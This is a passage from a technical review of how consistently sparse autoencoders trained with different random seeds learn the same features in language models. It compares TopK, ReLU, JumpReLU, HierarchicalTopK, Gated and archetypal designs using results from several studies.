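Paulo and Belrose mostly measured TopK SAEs. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a transformer layer) in Pythia-160M. Each run used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. Two runs shared 42% of their features under the strict count, which compares encoder rows as well as decoder directions. The cosine similarities of matched features formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

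An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, reports 53% for what seems to be the same experiment, with the same model, layer, dictionary size, amount of data and threshold. A ten-point gap between two studies of this kind probably shouldn't count for much.

The researchers then trained seven more SAEs. On average, 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would have no counterpart in any practical number of runs, though nine runs are too few to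 extrapolate far.

Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher $k$, and rose with longer training. The lowest overlap, 30%, came from TopK SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Their ratio of features to activation dimensions was roughly the same as that of the SAEs on smaller models, so the ratio doesn't explain the low overlap. The cause might be the absolute size of the dictionary or the language model itself.

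The EleutherAI post suggested that feature absorption causes the differences between runs, since different specific features might take over parts of a general one in each run. But absorption gets worse with fewer active features and longer training, and both changes raised overlap, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause. They found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, though researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream, the running sum of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

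Firing frequency was less consistently related to recurrence than in Song and colleagues' results. The features that fired most often tended to recur in all nine runs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. But many features without a counterpart fired more often than features that recurred in all nine. Song and colleagues may have missed this because they grouped pairs by the lower of the two firing rates.

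### Unshared features can be interpretable

To test whether unshared features are just noise, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. Using only that explanation, the model then had to distinguish 100 sequences that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. Its accuracy averaged 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well.

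One such feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its paired feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. The researchers chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. They conclude that a single run misses interpretable features that another run would have found. That follows if we accept the explanations, but the score only measures how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires. A feature could score well without playing any part in the language model's computation.

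### ReLU SAEs on GPT-2

Paulo and Belrose compared the designs on GPT-2 and found that ReLU and Gated SAEs both overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs. They report that TopK was more seed-dependent even at equal sparsity. They also cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs split features more often than ReLU SAEs.

Earlier work on GPT-2 also found ReLU SAEs stable. Braun and colleagues trained them on the residual stream with two seeds and found that the runs learned similar features, based on comparing each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. Paulo and Belrose summarise such results as showing that runs share more than 90% of their features, and note that the earlier SAEs were smaller than theirs. But those of Braun and colleagues were not obviously smaller. They started with 46,080 features, and the one analysed most closely still had about 26,000 alive after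 training.

Braun and colleagues also show that an L1 penalty isn't enough to make runs agree. They trained another SAE with the same ReLU encoder and kind of penalty, but replaced the reconstruction error with a loss that penalizes changes to the language model's predictions. Its features differed considerably between seeds. The features were consistent again when they added a term for reproducing the activations of later layers. The reconstruction target can therefore affect stability as much as the sparsity method does.

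### Differences in set-up that do not explain the reversal

The first version of Song and colleagues' paper obscured the conflict by attributing the 30% figure, which came from TopK, to standard SAEs. The later version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), drops that label. It also says that TopK isn't best on every criterion and limits its claim to agreement between runs.

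Gerasimov and colleagues used a set-up close to that of Song and colleagues but, like Paulo and Belrose, found ReLU more stable than TopK. Both groups trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of a small language model. Gerasimov and colleagues used layer 7 of GPT-2 and 1 billion training tokens, while Song and colleagues used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and 500 million tokens. Given this comparison, several possible explanations for the disagreement look weak.

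Dictionary size is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, since it was the same in both studies. Larger dictionaries lower overlap, which helps explain why Paulo and Belrose's percentages are so low, but not why the order of the designs changes. The source of the activations is also an unlikely cause. Paulo and Belrose used MLP outputs in their main experiment, but Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU ahead on the residual stream. Overlap was also nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M.

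There is more evidence that training length affects agreement. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Rankings can also change during training, as on Pythia-160M, where BatchTopK started below the Gated design and later overtook it. But ReLU SAEs don't seem to need long training to agree, because Braun and colleagues used only about 400 million tokens, fewer than Song and colleagues did.

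The disagreement may still come from the choice of language model. The results favouring ReLU from Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Braun and colleagues all came from GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. None of these studies compared ReLU with TopK on both GPT-2 and one of the other two models.

### Averaged cosine against a threshold

The PW-MCC of 0.82 and the shared fraction of 42% are on different scales, but the cosine groups that Song and colleagues published for TopK allow a rough conversion. In their data, 83% of pairs have a decoder cosine above 0.58 and the average over all pairs is 0.82, so more than half of all pairs must be above 0.7. The true share is probably much higher. Some of the gap between that share and 42% arises because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match and used a dictionary twice as large.

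Average cosine and shared fraction tend to move together because real cosines mostly fall into high and low clusters. Paulo and Belrose found that both measures responded in the same way to dictionary size, $k$ and training length. The two could in principle rank designs differently. If every pair in one design had a cosine of 0.69, its average would be 0.69, but its shared fraction would be zero at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and ReLU stayed ahead of TopK at every threshold they tried. So ReLU can rank first without the 0.7 threshold or the encoder requirement. A direct test would apply both measures to the same ReLU and TopK SAEs.

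### Dead features

According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested in the OpenReview discussion of their paper that different rates of dead features may explain part of the conflict.

Some evidence supports this. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many dead features, and the distribution of cosine similarities between matched features peaked near zero. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss for dead features, and ReLU did better than TopK in their runs.

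If the live ReLU features agreed as well as TopK's, at 0.82, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to the reported 0.47. This assumes that dead features match no better than random directions, and in 768 dimensions a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. That many dead features is plausible, because in the ReLU SAEs of Braun and colleagues at layer 6, about 44% of features were dead at one penalty and about 54% at a stronger one, and Song and colleagues selected the strongest penalty they tried. A shared fraction above 90% would also be hard to reach in such an SAE unless the count excluded dead features.

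The Gated results are harder to explain by dead features. Song and colleagues found few of them in their Gated SAEs, which nevertheless scored 0.74, below TopK. By the same arithmetic, dead features would explain that gap only if the Gated dictionary had about 12 percentage points more of them than TopK, and the paper describes only slightly more features that rarely activate. Dead features may therefore explain the poor ReLU score but not the whole reversal.

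### Choice of settings

Song and colleagues selected settings for agreement. On Pythia-160M, this gave TopK a low $k$ of 20, which favours overlap, and did not ensure that the chosen ReLU SAE was equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose controlled for sparsity and found the opposite order. The choice of settings therefore plausibly contributed to the disagreement, but TopK also led by a wide margin on Gemma-2-2B, where the chosen $k$ was 80 and the chosen ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range.

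The designs could also be fairly compared at equal reconstruction error instead of equal sparsity. The advantage could then be smaller, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU reconstructed the activations less well than TopK at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues (2026) report that designs with similar reconstruction can still differ substantially in agreement.

### Why TopK might be less stable

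If TopK really is less stable on some models, the reason is still conjecture. Paulo and Belrose added a possible explanation to the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026. With TopK, a tiny change in the pre-activations can swap one feature for another, which makes the reconstruction jump. They suggest that this discontinuity makes the loss more non-convex and so gives runs more places to diverge. ReLU has no such jump, because a feature's value falls continuously to zero.

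The Gated design doesn't fit this idea well. Its output also jumps when a gate opens, yet it overlapped more than TopK on GPT-2. The idea may still be right, because the gate weights learn from the continuous values in the extra loss term, not from the jump. None of these studies tested the idea by changing only the discontinuity.

The EleutherAI post offered a different guess, that L1-trained SAEs agree more because L1 training pushes less strongly for sparsity. The later measurements count against this because sparser TopK SAEs agreed more than less sparse ones, and ReLU SAEs kept their advantage when sparsity was equal.

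## Five sparsity rules compared over many runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five sparsity rules on one layer of GPT-2 and reported both reconstruction and stability for each. ReLU with an L1 penalty gave the most stable features, TopK and BatchTopK gave the least stable, and HierarchicalTopK and JumpReLU fell in between. However, ReLU reconstructed the activations worst at similar sparsity. It is still more stable than TopK at similar reconstruction, but needs almost three times as many active features to reach that reconstruction.

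### The 96-run experiment

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on the residual stream at layer 7. Every run used the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. As before, a stable feature has a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable one in at most 5%.

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Since 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, the remaining 38% must have averaged about 0.6.

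A cosine of 0.7 leaves room for matched features to have different effects, as Li found in image models. Li writes the relative squared error between what two features add to the activations as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activation values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. If $c = 0.7$ and the features otherwise fire identically, the error is 0.6, and no rescaling brings it below 0.51. Li predicts that two removals will have nearly the same effect only if the error is at most 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87.

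The percentages also vary somewhat within the paper. Its comparison of layers gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what seems to be the same TopK setting. That comparison used 21 runs per layer, which may partly explain the difference. Differences of a few points between designs are probably not worth interpreting.

### How JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK work

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Their rule has the same form as the one BatchTopK uses after training, except that each feature has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$ passes through unchanged if it is above $\theta_i$ and becomes zero otherwise.

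With ReLU, a feature may have a small positive pre-activation on inputs where it doesn't belong. Lowering its bias sets the feature to 0 on those inputs but also reduces its value on the inputs where it does belong. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 3 stays at 3.

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so large values cost no more than small ones. This makes the threshold hard to train, because on any single input a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes which features fire. The average loss over all inputs does change, however, and its gradient is

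$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

The expectation in brackets is how much reconstruction error rises when the feature stops firing on inputs at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the resulting drop in the sparsity penalty. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. Training estimates the gradient from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

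HierarchicalTopK comes from Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*. It keeps the TopK encoder but requires good reconstructions from fewer than $k$ features as well. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest activation values, the loss is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert x-\hat{x}_j\rVert_2^2$$

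Balagansky and colleagues trained a single SAE on Gemma-2 2B to work at every budget up to 128. It draws on the whole dictionary at every budget, whereas Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries of different sizes. The single SAE reconstructed at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for budgets of 32, 64 and 128.

### Stability at equal sparsity and at equal reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues gave every design 16,384 features on GPT-2's layer 7.

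| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
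| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 features active, 81% of ReLU's features are stable, compared with 52% of TopK's, but ReLU explains 83.3% of the variance, compared with TopK's 89.2%. HierarchicalTopK has 72% stable features and explains 1.6 percentage points less variance than TopK. Balagansky and colleagues' results on Gemma-2 2B don't show this drop in explained variance, so it may depend on the language model or the training set-up. JumpReLU has 62% stable features and explains 0.8 percentage points less variance than TopK.

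The differences in stability shrink when the rules are compared at similar reconstruction, but most remain. ReLU with 91 active features explains about as much variance as TopK with 32, but 76% of its features are stable, compared with 62% for TopK. HierarchicalTopK has 72% stable features, while TopK would have about 58% at the same explained variance, based on interpolating between two of its settings. JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 both have an explained variance of 0.902. JumpReLU has 60% stable features and 4% unstable ones, while TopK has 50% stable and 12% unstable.

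In the sparsest runs, with about 30 active features, JumpReLU and TopK are equally stable, and TopK reconstructs better. As the number of active features rises, TopK becomes steadily less stable, while JumpReLU's stability hardly changes.

BatchTopK matches TopK almost exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the hard limit on the number of active features is the main source of seed dependence, whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. They also tried archetypal SAEs but couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text.

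A second comparison extends the result for ReLU to other language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs on eight models, with five seeds each and about 60 active features. They counted the share of live features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to some feature in another run. ReLU was ahead on every model:

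| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5% | 43.2% | 75.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.3% | 45.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.3% | 60.4% | 73.8% |

Song and colleagues had found the opposite on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, so the choice of language model now seems unlikely to explain why their results conflict with Paulo and Belrose's. Delisle and Tan excluded dead features and held sparsity roughly equal, which makes dead features and the choice of settings more plausible causes. But their SAEs were much smaller, with only 3,072 features on GPT-2, and were trained on 5 million activations sampled repeatedly.

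The middle of the ranking is less certain. In a related set of runs on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found a shared fraction of 43% for a variant of JumpReLU with scheduled thresholds and 41% for Gated SAEs, both slightly below TopK's 47%. The Gated result also conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's.

### Why a penalty on activation values helps

Delisle and Tan trace part of TopK's instability to a few tokens with extremely large activations. Because of these tokens, about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that component equally well in many ways.

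Suppose an activation is $a$ times a direction $v$, with $a > 0$. One feature pointing along $v$ reconstructs it exactly, but so does a pair of features tilted away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm = \cos\varphi\,v \pm \sin\varphi\,u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\varphi}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\varphi$ is any tilt angle below 90°. The components along $u$ cancel. Every such pair has zero loss under TopK with $k \ge 2$, so different runs can learn different pairs.

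An L1 penalty removes the tie because the single feature has a value of $a$, while the pair's values add up to $a/\cos\varphi$, or $2a$ at a tilt of 60°. HierarchicalTopK should remove it too, because either member of the pair alone leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\varphi)$. At 60° that equals $a^2$, the same as reconstructing nothing. Delisle and Tan did not test HierarchicalTopK, but removing the tie may partly explain why it was more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

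They tested the L1 explanation by adding a penalty on activation values to TopK. On GPT-2, the fraction of the whole dictionary that was shared rose from 46% to 57%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. On Pythia-1.4B, a stronger penalty raised it from 63% to 79%, while the unexplained share of the variance outside the first principal component rose from 22.8% to 23.4%. These SAEs still had a hard limit on active features, so the limit cannot be the whole cause of TopK's instability.

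However, the penalty needs careful tuning. In a different set of GPT-2 runs, which also clipped large gradients, the penalty strength that had worked before left a median of only 53 live features.

The Gated design benefits from the same change. Its usual penalty gives no gradient to the parameters that only set a feature's magnitude. When Delisle and Tan also penalized the final activation values on GPT-2, the shared fraction rose from 41% to 55% and reconstruction improved.

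JumpReLU fits this account less well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an L1-style penalty may partly explain its stability, but the original JumpReLU design penalizes the number of active features, not the size of their activations.

### What unstable features respond to

In the 96-run experiment, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable features on 0.44%. A language model explained one unstable feature as responding to the letters "wr" at the start of words, and one stable feature as responding to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy, on a balanced test of 100 features.

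Unstable features also contributed little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features four times as large, which more than made up for unstable features firing less often. Removing the unstable features barely lowered explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing the smaller sets of stable features worsened both measures more.

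Random sets of features can miss a few unstable ones with large effects. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of their TopK SAEs on GPT-2 by how much next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Most of the top 50 were tilted features that jointly reconstruct the first principal component. If one is missing, the parts of the others perpendicular to that component no longer cancel. A typical GPT-2 dictionary had about 65 of these tilted features.

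Much of this damage occurs at the first token of a text, where GPT-2's activations are unusually large. When Delisle and Tan left that position out of the ranking, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. They also trained SAEs on activations without the first principal component and added it back to the output. This made the importance rankings more reliable, raising the matched share of the top 50 from 5.5% to 73%, but it did not make the dictionary more stable. The shared fraction of the whole dictionary fell slightly, from 47% to 44%.

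### Unstable features in shared subspaces

The tilted pairs show how runs can represent one direction differently. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that this also happens in larger subspaces, where runs learn the same subspace but span it with different directions.

They built artificial activations to test whether this could produce unstable features. Each activation was the sum of 8 directions drawn from a set of 100 in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were generic, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the generic directions in nearly every run, but features for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

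The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use for TopK does not apply to this set of directions, because it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent and any three directions in a plane are dependent. For example, directions at 0° and 90°, each with value 1, produce the same sum as directions at 30° and 60°, each with value 0.73. An SAE receives only the sum, which is not enough to determine which pair was active.

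But freely choosing directions within the plane can't explain a rate as low as 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so a random direction in the plane has a one-in-four chance of falling within that angle of a given feature. If another run had only five random directions in the plane, it would contain a match about 77% of the time. So either the learned features lie partly outside the plane, or each run places very few of them in it.

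Gerasimov and colleagues also show that some of the lost information remains in the reconstruction error. When only one unstable feature fires, adding its contribution back to the error gives a vector close to the true direction. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the 20 directions. The method works only if the number of directions is known. Retraining the encoder around the recovered directions did not improve reconstruction.

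The subspace evidence is weaker for GPT-2. The researchers measured effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly a set of directions spreads over them. Unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The main axes of the unstable features in one run also accounted for most of the same variation in other runs. But subspaces this large overlap substantially by chance. For a group of GPT-2 features spanning 455 dimensions, Delisle and Tan measured an overlap between runs of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 expected for random subspaces of that size.

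Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence that unstable features occupy a recognisable region. They trained a classifier on one run to identify unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on another run. They accept that the choice of basis may not explain every unstable feature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation. Some concepts vary continuously along a curved, low-dimensional surface, called a manifold. An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small region. Two runs could divide the same manifold differently without either being wrong.

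### An untrained network as a control

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic explanation as SAEs for the trained models.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialized GPT-2 and also measured stability. The SAEs could again get high explanation scores, but few of their features were stable, and this held across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The SAE recipe and the shared data order would have been present in both cases, so the stability in the trained GPT-2 depends on structure that the model learned.

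### Crowded features recur more often

Lim and colleagues asked whether one run is enough to predict which of its features will recur in other runs. For each feature, they measured neighbour crowding, its average cosine with the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary. They expected crowded features to be less stable, because training would have more freedom to rotate directions within a dense region.

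They found the opposite. For TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on Pythia-70m, ranking features by crowding placed a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. A classifier using six statistics from a single run reached 87%. The same classifier reached 77% on GPT-2 with the statistics rescaled for that model, while one trained on GPT-2 labels reached 82%.

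Stable features fired on the same tokens as their best matches in other runs, while the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features, even though a dense region offers many directions that could pass the 0.7 threshold by accident and make stability look higher than it was. This suggests that the stable features really are the same across runs, and is compatible with unstable ones resulting from different choices of basis.

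Stability depended heavily on $k$. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of features were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The activation vectors have 512 entries, so $k = 256$ is an unusually loose limit. The decline on GPT-2 was milder, from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$, under a stricter definition of stability.

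### Layer, dictionary size and training data

In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it to 65,536, the unstable share fell to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

They also varied the amount of training data for the main GPT-2 setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more data, the unstable share dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing slowly as the middle group shrank.

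Ghosh and colleagues used less data on Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B and saw the same rise as on Gemma-2-2B. For BatchTopK SAEs, the fraction of features shared with their 500-million-token reference rose from 1.7% at 5 million tokens to 15% at 50 million on Pythia-160M, and from 1.1% to 18% on Qwen3-8B. ReLU SAEs shared a larger fraction at every token count, reaching 32% on Pythia-160M and 30% on Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens.

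The ReLU figures may be inflated, because the matched pairs with identical index numbers came from ReLU SAEs. If those runs started from the same weights, any feature that died before training changed it would count as a perfect match.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when more data makes two SAEs agree. It assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. Under TopK, tilted pairs violate the second assumption because they all have the same loss, so extra data cannot make one better than another. This could be one reason for the 8% plateau.

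### A dictionary built from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues tried two other ways to raise stability. One changed the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little:

$$(x-\hat{x})^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}(x-\hat{x})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse numerically stable, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which gives the ordinary error, to 1. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the unstable share but substantially lowered explained variance.

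The other method combined features from several TopK runs. The researchers pooled the decoder directions, dropped near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 directions with the highest reappearance rates. They initialized a new SAE's dictionary with these directions and trained it on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On standard benchmarks, its explanation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its scores on two tests of targeted feature removal fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09.

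This stability comes from the starting point by design, so agreement between two SAEs built from the same pool would not be evidence of convergence. The reappearance rates used to choose the features are better evidence, because the source runs had different starting weights. Even the brief final training lowered some features' rates, which suggests less reproducible directions help reconstruction. The method also requires several full training runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a single run could reach the same stability without losing accuracy.

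## Archetypal autoencoders: keeping decoder directions inside the data's convex hull

An archetypal SAE builds each decoder direction as a weighted average of real activation vectors, whereas an ordinary SAE can point its directions anywhere in activation space. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design for image models. On DINOv2, archetypal runs agreed with each other more closely than TopK runs did, with a matched cosine of 0.927 against 0.542, and reconstruction was almost unchanged.

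Brzozowski and Chung attribute that agreement to the starting dictionary the runs shared. There is also a geometric reason to doubt that the constraint produces the agreement. If the data have a mean of zero, the constraint allows every direction in the space the data span.

### Archetypal analysis

The idea comes from a statistics paper, *Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994), which set out to describe a data set by a few extreme cases, called archetypes. One example used six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, meant to help design face masks. Principal component analysis, the usual way to summarise such data, gave patterns that no head could have, including negative distances between two points on the face.

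Archetypal analysis avoids this with two requirements. Each archetype $z_i$ must be a weighted average of data points $a_j$, and the method approximates each data point by a weighted average of archetypes:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad a_j \approx \sum_i V_{ji}\,z_i$$

All weights are non-negative, and the weights in each average sum to one. The method chooses both sets of weights to minimise the total squared error. The best single archetype is the mean of the data, but when there are several, the best ones can always lie on the outer boundary of the data, because averages of archetypes that are further apart can reach more points. In an analysis of 330 days of air-pollution measurements from the Los Angeles area, one of three archetypes was a hot summer day with high ozone.

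This method doesn't guarantee stability. Cutler and Breiman warn that outliers can move the archetypes and that adding an archetype can change the existing ones. Their algorithm alternates between the two sets of weights and can settle in a local optimum if the starting points are too close together. A later paper, *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining*, argues that the solution is unique in the same way as that of a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. Even if it is, that would not necessarily hold for SAEs, which keep only the first of the two requirements.

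### From archetypes to decoder directions

In the version by Fel and colleagues, the decoder directions are archetypes. The activation values must still be sparse and non-negative, but they don't have to sum to one.

Two sets describe what this allows. The convex hull of the data contains every weighted average of data points, and the cone contains every sum of data points with non-negative weights:

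$$\mathrm{conv}(A) = \Big\{\sum_j w_j a_j : w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j w_j = 1\Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{cone}(A) = \Big\{\sum_j w_j a_j : w_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

Let $A$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the activation vectors, and let the rows of $D$ (rather than its columns, as before) be the $m$ decoder directions. The archetypal dictionary is

$$D = WA$$

where every row of $W$ is non-negative and sums to one. Each decoder direction then lies in the hull. Leaving the bias aside, each reconstruction lies in the cone, because it is a sum of non-negative multiples of those directions.

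Rescaling a feature doesn't change the reconstruction, so only the direction of $d_i$ matters, not its length. The constraint allows a direction if some positive multiple of it lies in the hull. Unlike in archetypal analysis, nothing pushes the directions to the hull's boundary, because an SAE can shorten a direction without increasing the reconstruction error.

Suppose the data are three points in the plane, (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4). Their convex hull is a triangle. The weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) give the decoder direction (2.75, 1.75), which points about 32° above the horizontal. The lowest allowed direction passes through (4, 1), at 14°, and the highest passes through (3, 4), at 53°. An ordinary SAE can use all 360°, but an archetypal one is limited to this 39° wedge. Every point in the triangle has a height of at least 1, so the archetypal SAE cannot use the direction (1, 0) or any two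 opposite directions.

Fel and colleagues expect this to make runs agree. A free direction can end up far from the data, they argue, in a place that depends on the seed, and may not correspond to anything the larger network uses. They also prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. If the dictionaries come from data sets $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

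$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min\big(\lVert A\rVert_F, \lVert A'\rVert_F\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This bound is too loose to say anything about seeds. No point in the hull is longer than the longest activation vector, whose length we can call $R$, so two dictionaries from the same data can never differ by more than $2\sqrt{m}\,R$. For 250 million activation vectors of similar length, $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is about 16,000 times $R$. The inequality therefore holds even if the two dictionaries have nothing in common.

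### Centroids, relaxation and the training step

The full matrix $W$ would be far too large to train. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million activation vectors from one pass through the ImageNet images that Fel and colleagues used, so a dictionary of 3,840 directions would need about $10^{12}$ weights. They therefore group the activations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and replace the data with the cluster averages, or centroids:

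$$D = WC$$

With 32,000 centroids, $W$ has about 123 million entries, which is feasible but about 40 times as many as an ordinary dictionary with the same number of decoder directions.

Every k-means centroid is an average of data points, so the hull of the centroids lies inside the hull of the data. It is usually smaller because averaging removes the extreme points that archetypal analysis was designed to find. Fel and colleagues also tried four methods that select outlying or boundary points, but k-means worked best on DINOv2.

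To allow directions slightly outside this smaller hull, they add a correction with one row for each decoder direction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert_2 \le \delta$$

A-SAE is the version without the correction, and RA-SAE is the relaxed version that includes it. The paper's formula bounds the squared norm of $\Lambda$, but its code limits the length of each row to $\delta$, as written here. If a hull point has length $\ell$ greater than $\delta$, the correction can turn its direction by at most $\arcsin(\delta/\ell)$. With $\delta = 1$, that is about 6° for a hull point of length 10 and 30° for one of length 2.

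Training begins with $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so decoder direction $i$ starts at centroid $i$. At each step, the code sets negative entries of $W$ to zero and divides each row by its sum. For example, the row (0.9, −0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.75, 0, 0.25). The code then shortens any row of $\Lambda$ that is longer than $\delta$, computes $D$ and uses it to reconstruct the input. Gradient descent updates $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder, while $C$ stays fixed. The construction changes only the decoder, so it works with any sparsity rule. Fel and colleagues combined it with TopK.

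### On centred data, every direction is allowed

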